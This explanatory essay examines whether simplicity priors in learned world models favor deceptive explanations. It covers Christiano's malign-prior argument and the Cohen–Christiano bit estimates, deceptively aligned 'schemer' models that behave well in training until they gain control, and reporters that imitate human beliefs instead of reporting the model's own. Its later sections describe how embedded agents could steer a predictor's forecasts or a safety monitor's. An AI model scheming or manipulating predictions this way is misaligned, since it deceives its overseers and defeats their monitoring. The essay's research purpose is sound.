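# Whether simplicity priors favor deceptive or honest explanations in learned world models

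## Simplicity priors and three kinds of deceptive explanation

A simplicity prior gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions more weight before any evidence comes in. Some such rule is hard to avoid, because infinitely many explanations fit any finite body of data. AI safety researchers have asked whether this rule is dangerous, since some short explanations of what a predictor has observed may contain agents, or be agents, with a reason to mislead whoever relies on the predictions. If those explanations are shorter than the honest ones, a predictor with a simplicity prior will favor them.

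The question arises for any system that learns a world model, an internal account of how its observations come about. It matters especially for safety monitors built on Bayesian prediction, which would block an AI system's proposed action whenever the estimated probability of harm is too high.

### Updating over programs

Much of the theory uses a simple setting in which a predictor sees 0s and 1s one at a time and gives a probability for the next one. Its hypotheses are computer programs. Each program gives its own probabilities for the next bit and starts with a weight, called its prior. When a bit arrives, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. To forecast the next bit, the predictor averages the programs' forecasts using their current weights.

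This procedure, Bayesian updating, has a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data. A forecaster's loss on each bit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A confident correct forecast has a loss near 0, and a fifty-fifty forecast has a loss of 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves that the averaged predictor's total loss never exceeds that of any single hypothesis by more than −log₂ w, where w is that hypothesis's starting weight.

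That leaves the choice of starting weights. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed language, that specifies it. Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to give every program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and the result is the universal prior. For a string of observations x, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

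M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the number of bits in p. Coin flipping explains the exponent: someone who fed random bits to the computer would hit on one particular ten-bit program about once in 1,024 tries. The language must not allow one complete program to be the opening of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. After x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x). In this version the programs print definite bits instead of probabilities, so a program that gets a bit wrong drops out and the survivors keep their relative weights. The two versions define the same class of priors, as Sterkenburg explains.

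The universal prior gives a 110-bit program an initial weight of 2^(−110), so the predictor's total log loss can exceed that program's by at most 110 bits over all time. The prior is attractive because this excess loss is finite for any computable pattern the data follow. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so many of those bits could be lost on the one forecast that mattered.

No computer can evaluate M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general method can identify them all. (Running time doesn't affect a program's weight in M, but it does in speed priors.) Real systems have to use computable predictors instead. Sterkenburg sets out an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it never learns. One can construct this sequence by always choosing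 as the next bit one to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. Every predictor that anyone can run therefore relies on some assumption about what its data will be like.

### A ten-bit gap

Suppose an honest hypothesis takes 100 bits to specify and a deceptive one takes 110. Their prior weights are 2^(−100) and 2^(−110), so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the honest one.

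Data can reverse a simplicity prior's preference for the honest hypothesis. Suppose the honest hypothesis starts with a ten-bit advantage, and the observations include some bits that the deceptive hypothesis correctly predicts with certainty but the honest one treats as fair coin flips. Each such bit halves the honest hypothesis's weight relative to the deceptive one. The odds are even after ten of these bits and 1,024 to 1 in favor of the deceptive hypothesis after twenty. Ten bits is very little evidence for a system that learns from billions of observations.

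If the two hypotheses have given the same probability to every bit so far, each update has multiplied both weights by the same number. The odds are still 1,024 to 1 even after a trillion observations, and the deceptive hypothesis keeps 1/1,025 of their combined weight until their predictions differ. The first observation on which they differ may decide between them, but by then the predictor has issued its forecast and someone may have acted on it.

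A malign hypothesis contains a consequentialist, an agent that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. The hypothesis predicts well until the agent gains by making it predict falsely. Past accuracy is no evidence against such a hypothesis, so only the prior can make it less probable than an honest one that has predicted equally well.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) shows that the posterior of a single program that reproduces the data is, up to a constant factor, 2^(−k), where k is how many bits longer it is than the shortest such program. A deceptive program 50 bits longer than an honest one is therefore negligible on its own, while one that is 3 bits longer has an eighth of the honest program's weight. The number of programs also matters, since 1,024 separate programs of 110 bits together weigh as much as one program of 100 bits. The dispute is therefore about the combined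 weight of whole families of programs. A difference of a few dozen bits would decide it, and nobody can write the programs down.

### How much the language matters

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The invariance theorem is usually cited to show that this dependence is limited. It states that for any two universal programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the shortest A program for x and the shortest B program for x differ in length by at most c bits. Any B program can be turned into an A program by putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it, so the shortest A program is longer than the shortest B program by at most the length of the interpreter.

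*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the theorem with an invented language, "python^10", in which the computer deletes every letter outside quotation marks unless it appears ten times in a row. The command "print" therefore takes fifty characters instead of five. But Python's "exec" command runs any text in quotation marks after it, so a programmer can write "exec" once, in forty characters, and write everything else in ordinary Python. However contrived the language, the extra length stops growing as programs get longer.

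*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) makes the same point about LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but does not matter for long enough strings. In the universal prior, an additive constant in length becomes a constant factor in weight. For these reasons, researchers in the field usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) defends this practice on the grounds that the theory's predictions are only those that hold whichever machine one picks.

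That defense does not cover a comparison between two hypotheses of nearly equal length. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 100 bits in language A and the deceptive one takes 110. In language B, the single bit 0 is a complete program for the deceptive hypothesis, and a 1 followed by any A program means what that program means in A, so B can express everything A can. The deceptive hypothesis takes 1 bit in B and the honest one takes 101, which makes the odds 2^100 to 1 in favor of deception. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of 109.

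Nobody would choose B, but program lengths also differ widely between ordinary languages that nobody rigged. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reports program lengths for it from 6 bytes to 96, depending on the language. That difference of 90 bytes is 720 bits, or a factor of 2^720 in prior weight, which makes a gap of ten bits negligible by comparison.

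Sterkenburg notes that the complexities per bit of data given by two fixed machines converge as the data grow, but that if the data are fixed first and the machines chosen afterward, the difference "can be literally anything". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this freedom to construct, for any number m, a universal machine that has no programs of m bits or fewer. The usual limit on errors then gives no guarantee about the first m predictions. They accept that, for pure prediction, changing the machine alters the number of errors only by a constant. But they show that a bad choice can do lasting damage for AIXI, an idealized agent that also chooses actions using a universal prior.

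Averaging over universal machines only moves the arbitrary choice from the machine to the weights on machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines and ends up with the same class of priors as before. Most people in this debate have something like Python in mind as a "natural" machine. Sterkenburg argues that any case for such a machine has to come from outside the theory, which justifies all universal machines equally.

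Data cannot offset the choice of language between hypotheses that have predicted the same things. This is the situation that matters for deception, so the choice has its full effect here. It does not favor deceptive hypotheses in particular, since a language could just as well make them long. But an argument that deceptive hypotheses are short, or that honest ones are, has to name its language or show a difference in length that holds in any reasonable language.

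### Three cases of deception

A hypothesis can contain agents. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists several programs that would predict what a certain person will type next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. Another runs the whole universe from its beginning and reads off what the person types. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and send out what the person types. If those inhabitants care about what happens in our universe, they have an incentive to alter the output at a moment that suits them, even though the predictor that averages over all these programs has no aims. An honest hypothesis can also contain agents, such as the typist, but none of them chooses the forecast for its effect on whoever reads it.

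A learned model can also have a goal of its own. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, borrows an illustration from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large company and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help. Sycophants want to please the child and will make the business look healthy. Schemers want the company for their own purposes and behave well until they control it. A deceptively aligned model is like the schemer, in that it pursues its own goal and behaves well in training only because that serves the goal. During training it behaves the same as a model that wants what its designers want, so which of the two emerges depends on the biases of the training process.

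An honest trained model of this sort behaves well because it has the aim its designers intended, though it may still say false things. The talk's example is a language model that copies a common programming bug although it could, in some sense, write the correct code. In the talk, this counts as dishonesty, but the model has no ulterior purpose and is not deceptively aligned.

The last case requires no hidden agents or hidden goals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a diamond vault run by an AI system that predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows it. To predict that picture, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere. Its owners add a reporter, a component trained to answer questions, and ask whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could be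 a direct translator, which answers from what the system has inferred about the world and says no. It could also be a human imitator (the "human simulator" of Christiano and colleagues), which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and says yes. Both give the same answers to training questions that people can answer correctly.

A reporter is honest if its answers match the model's beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and contrasts honest answers with answers that people would evaluate as true. An honest reporter can still be wrong if the model is wrong, and a dishonest one, such as the human imitator, can be right nearly all the time where people are hard to fool.

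Some authors apply the word "honest" to a predictor as a whole. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest predictor as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Such a predictor's outputs depend on the prior, the class of models and the data, not on any preference about the effects of its answers, though it can still be mistaken. The definition rules out a predictor that schemes but not agents inside a hypothesis, because a predictor that faithfully reports a posterior full of malign hypotheses meets the definition and still misleads its users. Bengio and colleagues consider a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor, but they need a separate argument about how rare dangerous patterns of error are to address this case.

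### Four things that can be simple

When someone says that deception is "simple", the claim may be about any of these:

- A program. Its simplicity is its length in bits in a fixed language, and the universal prior measures nothing else. Arguments about agents inside a hypothesis are usually of this type.
- A goal, given a world model. A capable model already represents a great deal about the world, including what its designers want. The relevant length is then only the extra information needed to pick out a goal from what is already there. Many arguments about deceptive alignment turn on it.
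- A function that a network computes. Here the measure is how readily a network comes to compute the function. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues in which they set the parameters of a small network at random and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. The frequency of a function tracked 2^(−K), where K is a complexity score based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. Sterkenburg warns against reading this as an approximation of the universal prior, since any computable predictor fits some measure of description length.
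- A causal theory stated in language. Bengio and colleagues propose a prior over causal models written in natural language, mathematics and code, with exponentially less weight on longer ones.

A conclusion about one simplicity prior can fail for another. A program that runs a toy universe for a billion billion steps may be only a few hundred bits long, but a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation on each input and could not run the simulation. The program's length is therefore a poor guide to what training would find. Similarly, a goal may take very few bits to specify within a rich world model but be useless to a model that lacks the machinery to plan for it, and the goal's length does not count that machinery.

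The lengths of the explanations change again when they are written in natural language. "Someone is falsifying the readings" takes only five words because English already has words for people and fraud, whereas a program that had to build the same person out of elementary operations would be enormous. The causal models that Bengio and colleagues have in mind must also include a mechanism for each variable, so the full theory is longer than those five words. How short the deceptive explanation is depends on how much of that mechanism a word is allowed to stand in for.

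## Why a universe containing agents can be a short hypothesis

A program that described an agent part by part would be enormous, but a program can also produce agents by specifying the laws of a universe in which they evolve. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this second kind of program can be very short. If he is right, universes containing agents may account for most of the universal prior's weight wherever someone uses it to make an important decision.

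Christiano's example is a camera that someone builds for an AI system. A predictor with the universal prior receives the camera's bits, and people make economically significant decisions based on its forecasts. Up to its claim about length, the argument has these steps:

1. A few bits are enough to specify a universe with simple laws that can support life.
2. If a program runs such a universe for long enough, agents will probably evolve and take control of much of it. The program never has to describe them.
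3. Some of these agents will want to influence other universes, and will see that they can do so through predictors that use the universal prior.
4. They can simulate other universes, find those predictors and work out what data they receive.
5. They can reproduce this data at a place in their own universe from which a short rule would read it.
6. A program that gets the data directly from our universe must specify where in that universe the camera is and how events there become bits.
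7. So "their universe plus a pointer to the simulation" may be no longer than "our universe plus a pointer to our sensor".

Whether the agents could then use their weight to mislead anyone is a further question.

Premise 6 is the least disputed. Our physics may have a short description, but the camera's position does not follow from it. Picking one planet out of a billion billion takes about 60 bits, and the program must then find the camera, follow it as it moves, and convert the state of its circuits into 0s and 1s. Even Michael Cohen, a researcher who rejects Christiano's conclusion, agrees this description is so long that one cannot immediately rule out a shorter rival.

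A program that produces its output indirectly can be shorter than one that produces it directly. In the invented language python^10, for example, the shortest way to write nearly any program is to call ordinary Python. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's 2020 exposition of Christiano's argument, adds that if python^10 had some security property that Python lacked, the shortest programs would not have it, because they would all run through Python. Similarly, if the predictor's language happens to describe a universe of agents very briefly, and those agents simulate our universe, the shortest program for our data may run through them.

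### Sixteen bytes for a universe

Xu tries to quantify premises 1 and 2, using Conway's Game of Life as the universe. The rules take 4 bytes, the starting pattern 8, and the instruction for reading out data 2, for a total of 14 bytes. Xu rounds this to "maybe 16" and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

The figure for the rules comes from the shortest known program for the game. A friend of Xu's who writes such programs for fun judged that it contains about 4 bytes of information. Xu uses the shortest program because agents can concentrate on predictors whose language makes the agents' universe simple. But for any particular predictor, only the program's length in that predictor's own language counts, and that can be many times greater.

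The other two figures are guesses. Eight bytes are enough for the starting pattern if some arrangement of cells in an eight-by-eight block would eventually give rise to intelligent life. Xu, who disclaims expertise here, points to a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. These patterns are weak evidence for the figure because growth and copying fall far short of intelligence. Two bytes are enough for reading out data if a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps" is sufficient and the agents can control the cell. Christiano's estimate that Turing machines with two to four states can probably run universes hospitable to life is also a guess.

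Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits, is far too wide to show which hypothesis is simpler when a difference of a few dozen bits matters. But much of the uncertainty may cancel out, because the honest hypothesis also has to specify a universe that supports life. Christiano makes this point in reply to a critic who had counted the complexity of producing agents only against the malign hypothesis.

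Xu then compares the 16 bytes with the information in the predictor's observations. Before anyone uses the universal prior for an important decision, the data will show that someone is using the prior, that the decision is important, and which programming language defines the prior. Xu guesses that this takes at least a megabyte, and concludes that every program that still fits the data is at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe of agents would take at most a thousand of those bytes, and the rest could specify details that make its inhabitants more likely to care about this particular decision.

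The megabyte is a weaker guess than the 16 bytes, and Xu admits to possibly reasoning backwards. A short program can produce a megabyte of observations if they follow from simple laws, just as a short program can print a million zeros. If our universe is simple, the honest hypothesis may be far shorter than a million bytes too. The agents' program has to be shorter than that hypothesis, however much data they both explain.

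One objection to premise 3 is that a program that predicts the first N bits correctly and then turns malign seems bound to be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, since it must also contain the instruction to turn. Xu replies that the program contains no such instruction. The agents work out for themselves that they should predict well until it suits them to stop, and their reasoning follows from the laws and the starting pattern, just as their bodies do.

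This reply defeats the objection as stated, but the plan still carries a penalty. If only one in 1,000 such universes produces agents who carry it out, the programs' combined weight falls by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. Christiano accepts a penalty of about this size and considers it minor. Cohen answers that 10 bits may be small compared with the length of a world's description, but not compared with the difference in length between two descriptions.

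### Reaching the output

The objections to premise 5 are about what the agents can control. In the Game of Life, one of the simplest ways to read out data is to record a single cell from the first step onward. Agents evolve only much later, after that cell has produced a long string they did not influence. In our universe, most places are too far away for us ever to affect.

Christiano replies, according to Xu, that the honest hypothesis has the same problem. A program that predicts what someone will type must also start reading at the right time, and a simple rule that starts at the beginning of the universe would be useless for that. A late starting time can also have a short description, as 10^100 does, and agents could pick such a moment and prepare for it.

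Cohen's more fundamental criticism starts from the usual formal setup, in which a machine calculates on work tapes and prints its results on a separate output tape that it can write to but never read. Agents who live on the work tapes can study the physics of their world, but they can never observe what the machine prints or discover the rule by which it prints. Cohen gives the example of a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That allows 3^80 possible rules, so the agents lack about 127 bits of information about which one applies. For every machine that prints a 1 at some point, there is also an equally likely one that prints a 0 there. Cohen concludes that malign models do not form the bulk of the prior, because agents who wanted to control the output would not know how.

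Christiano answers that the agents do not need to know the rule. Suppose they send out a stream of high-energy photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. The stream first reproduces the camera's past data and then adds the bit they want the predictor to expect next. A program that reads the two frequencies the wrong way round outputs the inverted string, which fails to match the past data, so it is ruled out long before the added bit. The surviving programs that read the photons therefore all read them as the agents intended.

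The agents can also try many methods at once. In a Game of Life universe, they could write the data into one cell over consecutive steps, or build copies of it in a vast number of places. An honest program set in the same universe might have to find a moving piece of a hard drive and read its magnetization, a pattern spread over a huge number of cells. Christiano thinks that among short programs, rules that read a deliberate signal are far more common than rules that read data from an ordinary camera.

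In the photon example, the past data break the symmetry between 0 and 1. Cohen later conceded that the agents can infer that the output is probably simple relative to their world, so writing a string somewhere makes that string slightly more likely to be printed. But Cohen still expected their influence to be very small, and Christiano's examples do not establish how many bits the shortest controllable rule would take.

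### Wei Dai's accounting

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the universe where someone is using the universal prior Predictoria, and the universe of the would-be manipulators Adversaria. The post quotes a calculation by the researcher Wei Dai that compares the two hypotheses term by term. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is already available. To keep things simple, Wei Dai gives both universes the same deterministic physics P and lets their starting conditions differ. The two lengths are then

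Predictoria: K(P) + K(its starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the planet | the rest)

Adversaria: K(P) + K(its starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | the rest)

The physics term is the same in both lines and cancels. The starting conditions differ, but there is no obvious reason for Adversaria's to be longer. Its civilization, computers and schemes add nothing to the program, because they result from running P forward. Wei Dai's claim that the totals are nearly equal depends on this.

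The comparison then depends on the pointers. Wei Dai imagines that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations in parallel, each a full-scale physical copy of Predictoria with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. Each copy is about as hard to point to as the original, so it has about the same weight. Together the copies would outweigh the original by a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits. The argument also requires that a fair share of civilizations like ours go on to run such simulations. Wei Dai accepts that some will not, but expects the number of copies to make up for it.

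A trillion is too large a multiplier in general. The pointers into a universe share its weight, so the combined weight of the copies it contains cannot exceed its own, however many there are. A single simulation might also have a shorter pointer than any one of a trillion, since the pointer would not have to distinguish it from the others. In the discussion under the post, Wyeth denies that a civilization gets a trillion times as much weight from running a trillion simulations as from running one.

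Wyeth adds a term missing from Wei Dai's two lines. A complete description of a simulation that departs from normal physics must also specify when the departure happens. Fewer than 2^k moments have descriptions shorter than k bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as time goes on. Each one that passes without a departure rules out the programs that placed the departure there, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this type. This could take many years, however, because the length needed to describe a moment grows very slowly.

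### The free part of the pointer

If Adversaria and our universe have different physics, the agents' hypothesis needs extra bits to specify Adversaria's laws and then to pick out a simulation that runs on our laws. But it needs fewer bits for the rest of the pointer.

According to Wyeth, the Adversaria hypothesis can leave out most of the pointer, the bits an honest program needs to locate its data in the universe. The universal prior does not favor data that observers receive over data from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. An honest program therefore has to specify that its data come from a sensor, attached to a robot or a brain, on an inhabited planet. The agents in Adversaria have no reason to copy data from the inside of a star, since nobody there makes decisions. Nearly everything they send is data that some decision maker is using, so a program that reads their signal needs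 no extra bits to narrow the search to decision makers.

Christiano argues that a string's importance does not make the honest pointer to it shorter. The objection he is answering is that if a string is useful to predict, there should be some simple reason for this, and that reason should help a program find the string. But a camera on which some robot bases its decisions, he says, is no simpler to specify than any other place on Earth, only more important. An honest program would have to spell out what "important" means, whereas the agents simply look for decisions they care about.

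But the agents can shorten the hypothesis only so much. Adversaria's physics produces intelligent life that spreads through its whole universe, so a program that contains this physics can describe "intelligence" in few further bits. An honest program could also include Adversaria's laws, purely as a definition of intelligence, and use that definition to find the sensor in Predictoria. Wyeth infers that describing the sensor's location cannot take many more bits than describing Adversaria's physics. The agents' hypothesis therefore needs at least about as many bits for Adversaria's laws as it saves in locating the sensor. On this reasoning, the two hypotheses might be close in length, but the agents' version should not be hundreds of bits shorter.

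### The anthropic update

In Christiano's argument, the agents also have an advantage that a simple count of laws and pointers leaves out. A program that has to cover many possible data streams must spread its weight over all of them, but agents who care about only a few streams can put all their weight on those. They can first work out which predictors would give them much weight. If their universe is simple in a certain programming language, only predictors whose prior uses that language or a similar one will do so, and the agents can ignore the rest. Participants in the debate call this the "anthropic update", because the agents draw conclusions from the kind of universe they find themselves in.

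Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language. Agents who ignore the others can give each remaining universe a million to a billion times as much weight, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them, they gain another factor of 1,000, for a total of 30 to 40 bits. In Christiano's more extreme illustration, one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, and the agents gain about 50 bits. All of these fractions are guesses, and the agents can gain these bits only when the decision at hand is among those they guessed would matter.

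Cohen argues against Christiano that this calculation doesn't require agents. A program could apply the update directly by taking the universal prior, keeping only the strings that matter to decision makers in important worlds, and predicting from those. It would contain no agents that might later lie. Christiano responds that such a program would have to describe the universal prior in its own language, and that even simple interpreters are far longer than the simplest universes one can write in the same language. Cohen thinks the agents face the same overhead, since worlds where simple computations arise on their own seem at least as common as worlds where life does.

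The two eventually compared their estimates. For each step, Cohen gave a best guess in bits and a range with a 50% chance of containing the revised guess after another hour's thought.

| What the program has to pay for | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet begun to print | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
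| They decide to send out the updated prior | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray the predictor later | 5 | 1–12 |
| *Alternative: a direct program for the update* | 30 | 18–100 |

The agents' route takes 96 bits and the direct one takes 30, which would give the direct, honest program 2^66 times as much prior weight. Christiano objected that the first three rows treat the two sides unequally, because the direct program is allowed to search through many possible worlds for important decisions. A rival program could search the same worlds for any pattern that agents had the power to create, and would not need separate bits for evolution, timing and a lucky guess. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits, and gave a very preliminary estimate that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

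Christiano also found the values in the next two rows surprisingly high, though "not totally indefensible". Together they imply that only one civilization in a million tries to influence the prior in this way. Keeping Cohen's 20 bits for those rows and adding the 15 for the search still gives the honest program a lead of at most 35 bits. A lead that large would be decisive if it were real, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in several of the rows.

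### A predictor outside its own world

Wyeth had previously rejected Christiano's argument on the grounds that inference from the universal prior is correct. On that view, if the prior assigns substantial probability to being in a simulation, people should too, and there is no attack to worry about. Conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, changed Wyeth's mind.

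The universal prior ranges over programs that print the data, and gives no extra weight to programs in which a computer inside the world is making the predictions. People know that whoever reasons about our universe is part of it, so they are not surprised that their observations come from somebody's eyes or instruments. Solomonoff's predictor does not start with this knowledge, so its hypotheses need extra bits to explain why the data come from such a source. A hypothesis in which agents chose to simulate decision makers explains this in few bits. The universal prior may therefore give such hypotheses more weight than we should.

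Wyeth compares this with an argument for God that might appeal to someone who believes the mind is separate from the physical world. It would be surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in creatures like itself. The argument is convincing only to someone who has no better explanation of why thinking beings, and not rocks, observe the world.

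Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, argues in a review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the problem of malign hypotheses threatens any sufficiently powerful AI system whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Hypotheses that refer to observations need "bridge rules" that connect the physics of a world to what the system perceives, and malign hypotheses incur a smaller complexity penalty for these rules. On this view, the details of Solomonoff's prior hardly matter. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument.

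Some recent mathematical work addresses this gap. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI really does fail in the ways commonly alleged when it is part of the world it acts in. They focus on a version that uses the universal distribution to predict its own actions as well as its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies priors over pairs of an agent's policy and its environment, and proves that the Solomonoff prior always treats the two as dependent. An agent with such a prior can therefore learn about its environment from its own behavior, which is a step toward a predictor that counts itself as part of the world.

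Wyeth no longer finds an obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but still doubts that it works. Adversaria would have to meet a long list of conditions:

- Its laws and starting conditions must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence outright, it would do better to use that description to point at the predictor in Predictoria.
- This must probably happen fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be too long, a difficulty Wyeth credits to Abram Demski.
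- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes with which they have no causal contact. Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake.
- They need enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other universes that are trying the same thing, although no computable universe can calculate the universal prior exactly and so work out what the others will do.

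Predictoria must also be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will need many more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants or machines must be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

Some of these conditions reduce the agents' weight much less than others. If one civilization in 1,000 cares about distant universes, the agents' weight falls by only 10 bits. But they get no weight by this route if every universe simple enough to compete lacks the computing power to simulate ours, and nobody knows whether that is so. Even if every condition is met, Wyeth sees no drastic advantage for Adversaria at the outset, and expects it to lose weight as time passes without an intervention. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Any real robot would have to use an approximation to Solomonoff induction, and Wyeth leaves open whether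 the argument applies to such approximations.

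## Whether such agents could steer the predictions

Agents inside a malign hypothesis can move a forecast only as far as their share of the posterior weight allows. If the honest hypotheses give an event probability h, the malign ones give it m, and the malign ones have a share w of the weight, the predictor forecasts (1 − w)h + wm. With a share of one in a thousand, the agents can raise a forecast from zero to 0.1%, which might be enough to set off a false alarm. They need almost all the weight to make a likely event look nearly impossible, because the forecast cannot fall below (1 − w)h.

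The agents also have to know which bits to send, which in Christiano's scenario requires simulating the predictor's world. Critics doubt that the agents would have the ability or the resources to do this, and some expect the efforts of rival groups of agents to cancel out.

### Reasoning about a prior that nobody can compute

No program can calculate the universal prior, so agents who live inside one cannot calculate it either. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist built an objection on this in 2024, in one of the posts that LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists as variations on Christiano's argument. The agents' program is short, so they can influence the universal prior, but if a universe contains a device that really computes it, they cannot simulate that device. If the universe contains only a computable approximation, they can simulate it. But anyone who designs an approximation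 for practical use will favor fast programs, and the agents' program is extremely slow, so they cannot influence the result.

Self-reference makes this worse. If the procedure runs the agents' program among its hypotheses, the agents must simulate themselves, along with irrelevant galaxies, in order to simulate the procedure. The simulation therefore runs slower than their own world. By the time they see the simulated procedure read their world's output, that moment is already in their past. They might guess that the procedure will reread a location it has read once, but to decide what to write there, they would have to forecast the distant future of another world.

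The best reply is that one can understand a process well enough to influence it without running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess, without simulating the government, how officials will judge the advice and where the other nine experts are weak. A chess program can play well even if it models both players as moving at random beyond a certain depth. Prediction algorithms also differ greatly in efficiency, so agents inside a hypothesis may use a more efficient one than the predictor that contains them. This would be impossible only if the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing time.

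nostalgebraist answered that a small error in the approximation need not have a small effect. The layer of slowed air next to an airplane wing is very thin, but a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The agents' approximation of the prior contains other agents with a cruder approximation, who contain others in turn, and nobody has shown that this series settles down.

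Another participant raised the paradox that agents who could read their own future in the prior could choose to do the opposite. Christiano had worked on reflective oracles, which avoid the contradiction by answering with probabilities. But then the only consistent answer may be a coin flip, and any message that depended on it would be noise. The reply was that few cases are this extreme. If the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the prediction, the prediction still supplies 99 bits. Neither side produced a formal model, so the objection shows that Christiano's argument is missing a step, but not that the step is impossible.

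*The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal* (Steiner, 2022) supplies part of that step for the ideal case. In its example, a universe is computable except that someone in it comes across an oracle, a device that returns the true universal prior. The agents can simulate this universe up to the first question put to the oracle, since nothing uncomputable has happened yet. They copy the data that the person is about to give the oracle into a simple place in their own universe, then add the continuation they want.

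The agents cannot compute the oracle's answer, but they can simulate what follows from each possible answer, which requires one extra bit of description for every bit of output. The honest programs need these extra bits too, because the oracle's output looks like noise to every program. If the agents already control the answer, they know what it will be and don't need the extra bits. Steiner's construction does not help them against the approximations that people might actually build, where nostalgebraist's point about speed still applies.

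### What the simulations cost

The universal prior does not penalize running time, but any computers the agents use to study distant predictors are unavailable for whatever they value at home. In an exposition of the argument, Xu replies that the computation required is roughly fixed and can be spread over many universes, and that some civilizations will have so much computing power that simulating simpler universes takes little of it. Xu concedes that the agents need more computation if the use of the prior depends on precise historical detail.

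It probably does depend on such detail, since a single wrong bit in the camera's record makes a simulation useless to the agents. They could send out many versions of the record, hoping that one is exact, but those versions would share the weight of the agents' universe.

A commenter under Steiner's post doubted that a universe with enough computing power could be simple, and expected its description to lengthen with the size and age of the universes it had to simulate. Steiner replied that a short program can perform unlimited computation. It can run the first of all possible programs for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets any number of steps. The commenter accepted the example but said the computing power that matters is what the inhabitants can use before their output is read. A program that runs everything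 is more than exponentially slow, so the useful results might arrive very late.

This is the better of the two points. A universe can contain computation that its inhabitants don't control in time. For example, the Game of Life has an unlimited grid, but nobody knows how long any inhabitants it might have would take to build the necessary machines.

### Agents with opposite aims

If many civilizations try to influence the same forecast, some will push it up and others down. Perhaps their efforts cancel out, and since they can foresee this, perhaps none will try.

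Exact cancellation would require both sides to have equal weight, which is unlikely under a prior that halves a program's weight with every extra bit. Xu adds that groups with different values will often care about different decisions, so only one group may be interested in a given forecast. Even 100 equally matched groups could share the influence by lottery, each acting 1% of the time. Christiano expects them to do much better than that, because a lottery is only one of their options.

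Even if the malign hypotheses cancelled each other out, the forecast would not be accurate. Suppose they hold 99% of the weight, split evenly between a 0 and a 1. The forecast is then close to fifty-fifty whatever the honest hypotheses imply, so the user loses that information even though the agents have failed to steer the forecast.

Wyeth notes in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that agents who fail to coordinate might still have enough in common to push in the same direction. Matolcsi suggests they could all push us to hand power to an AI tasked with estimating what agents like them want and providing it, since they would all gain from this whatever they want.

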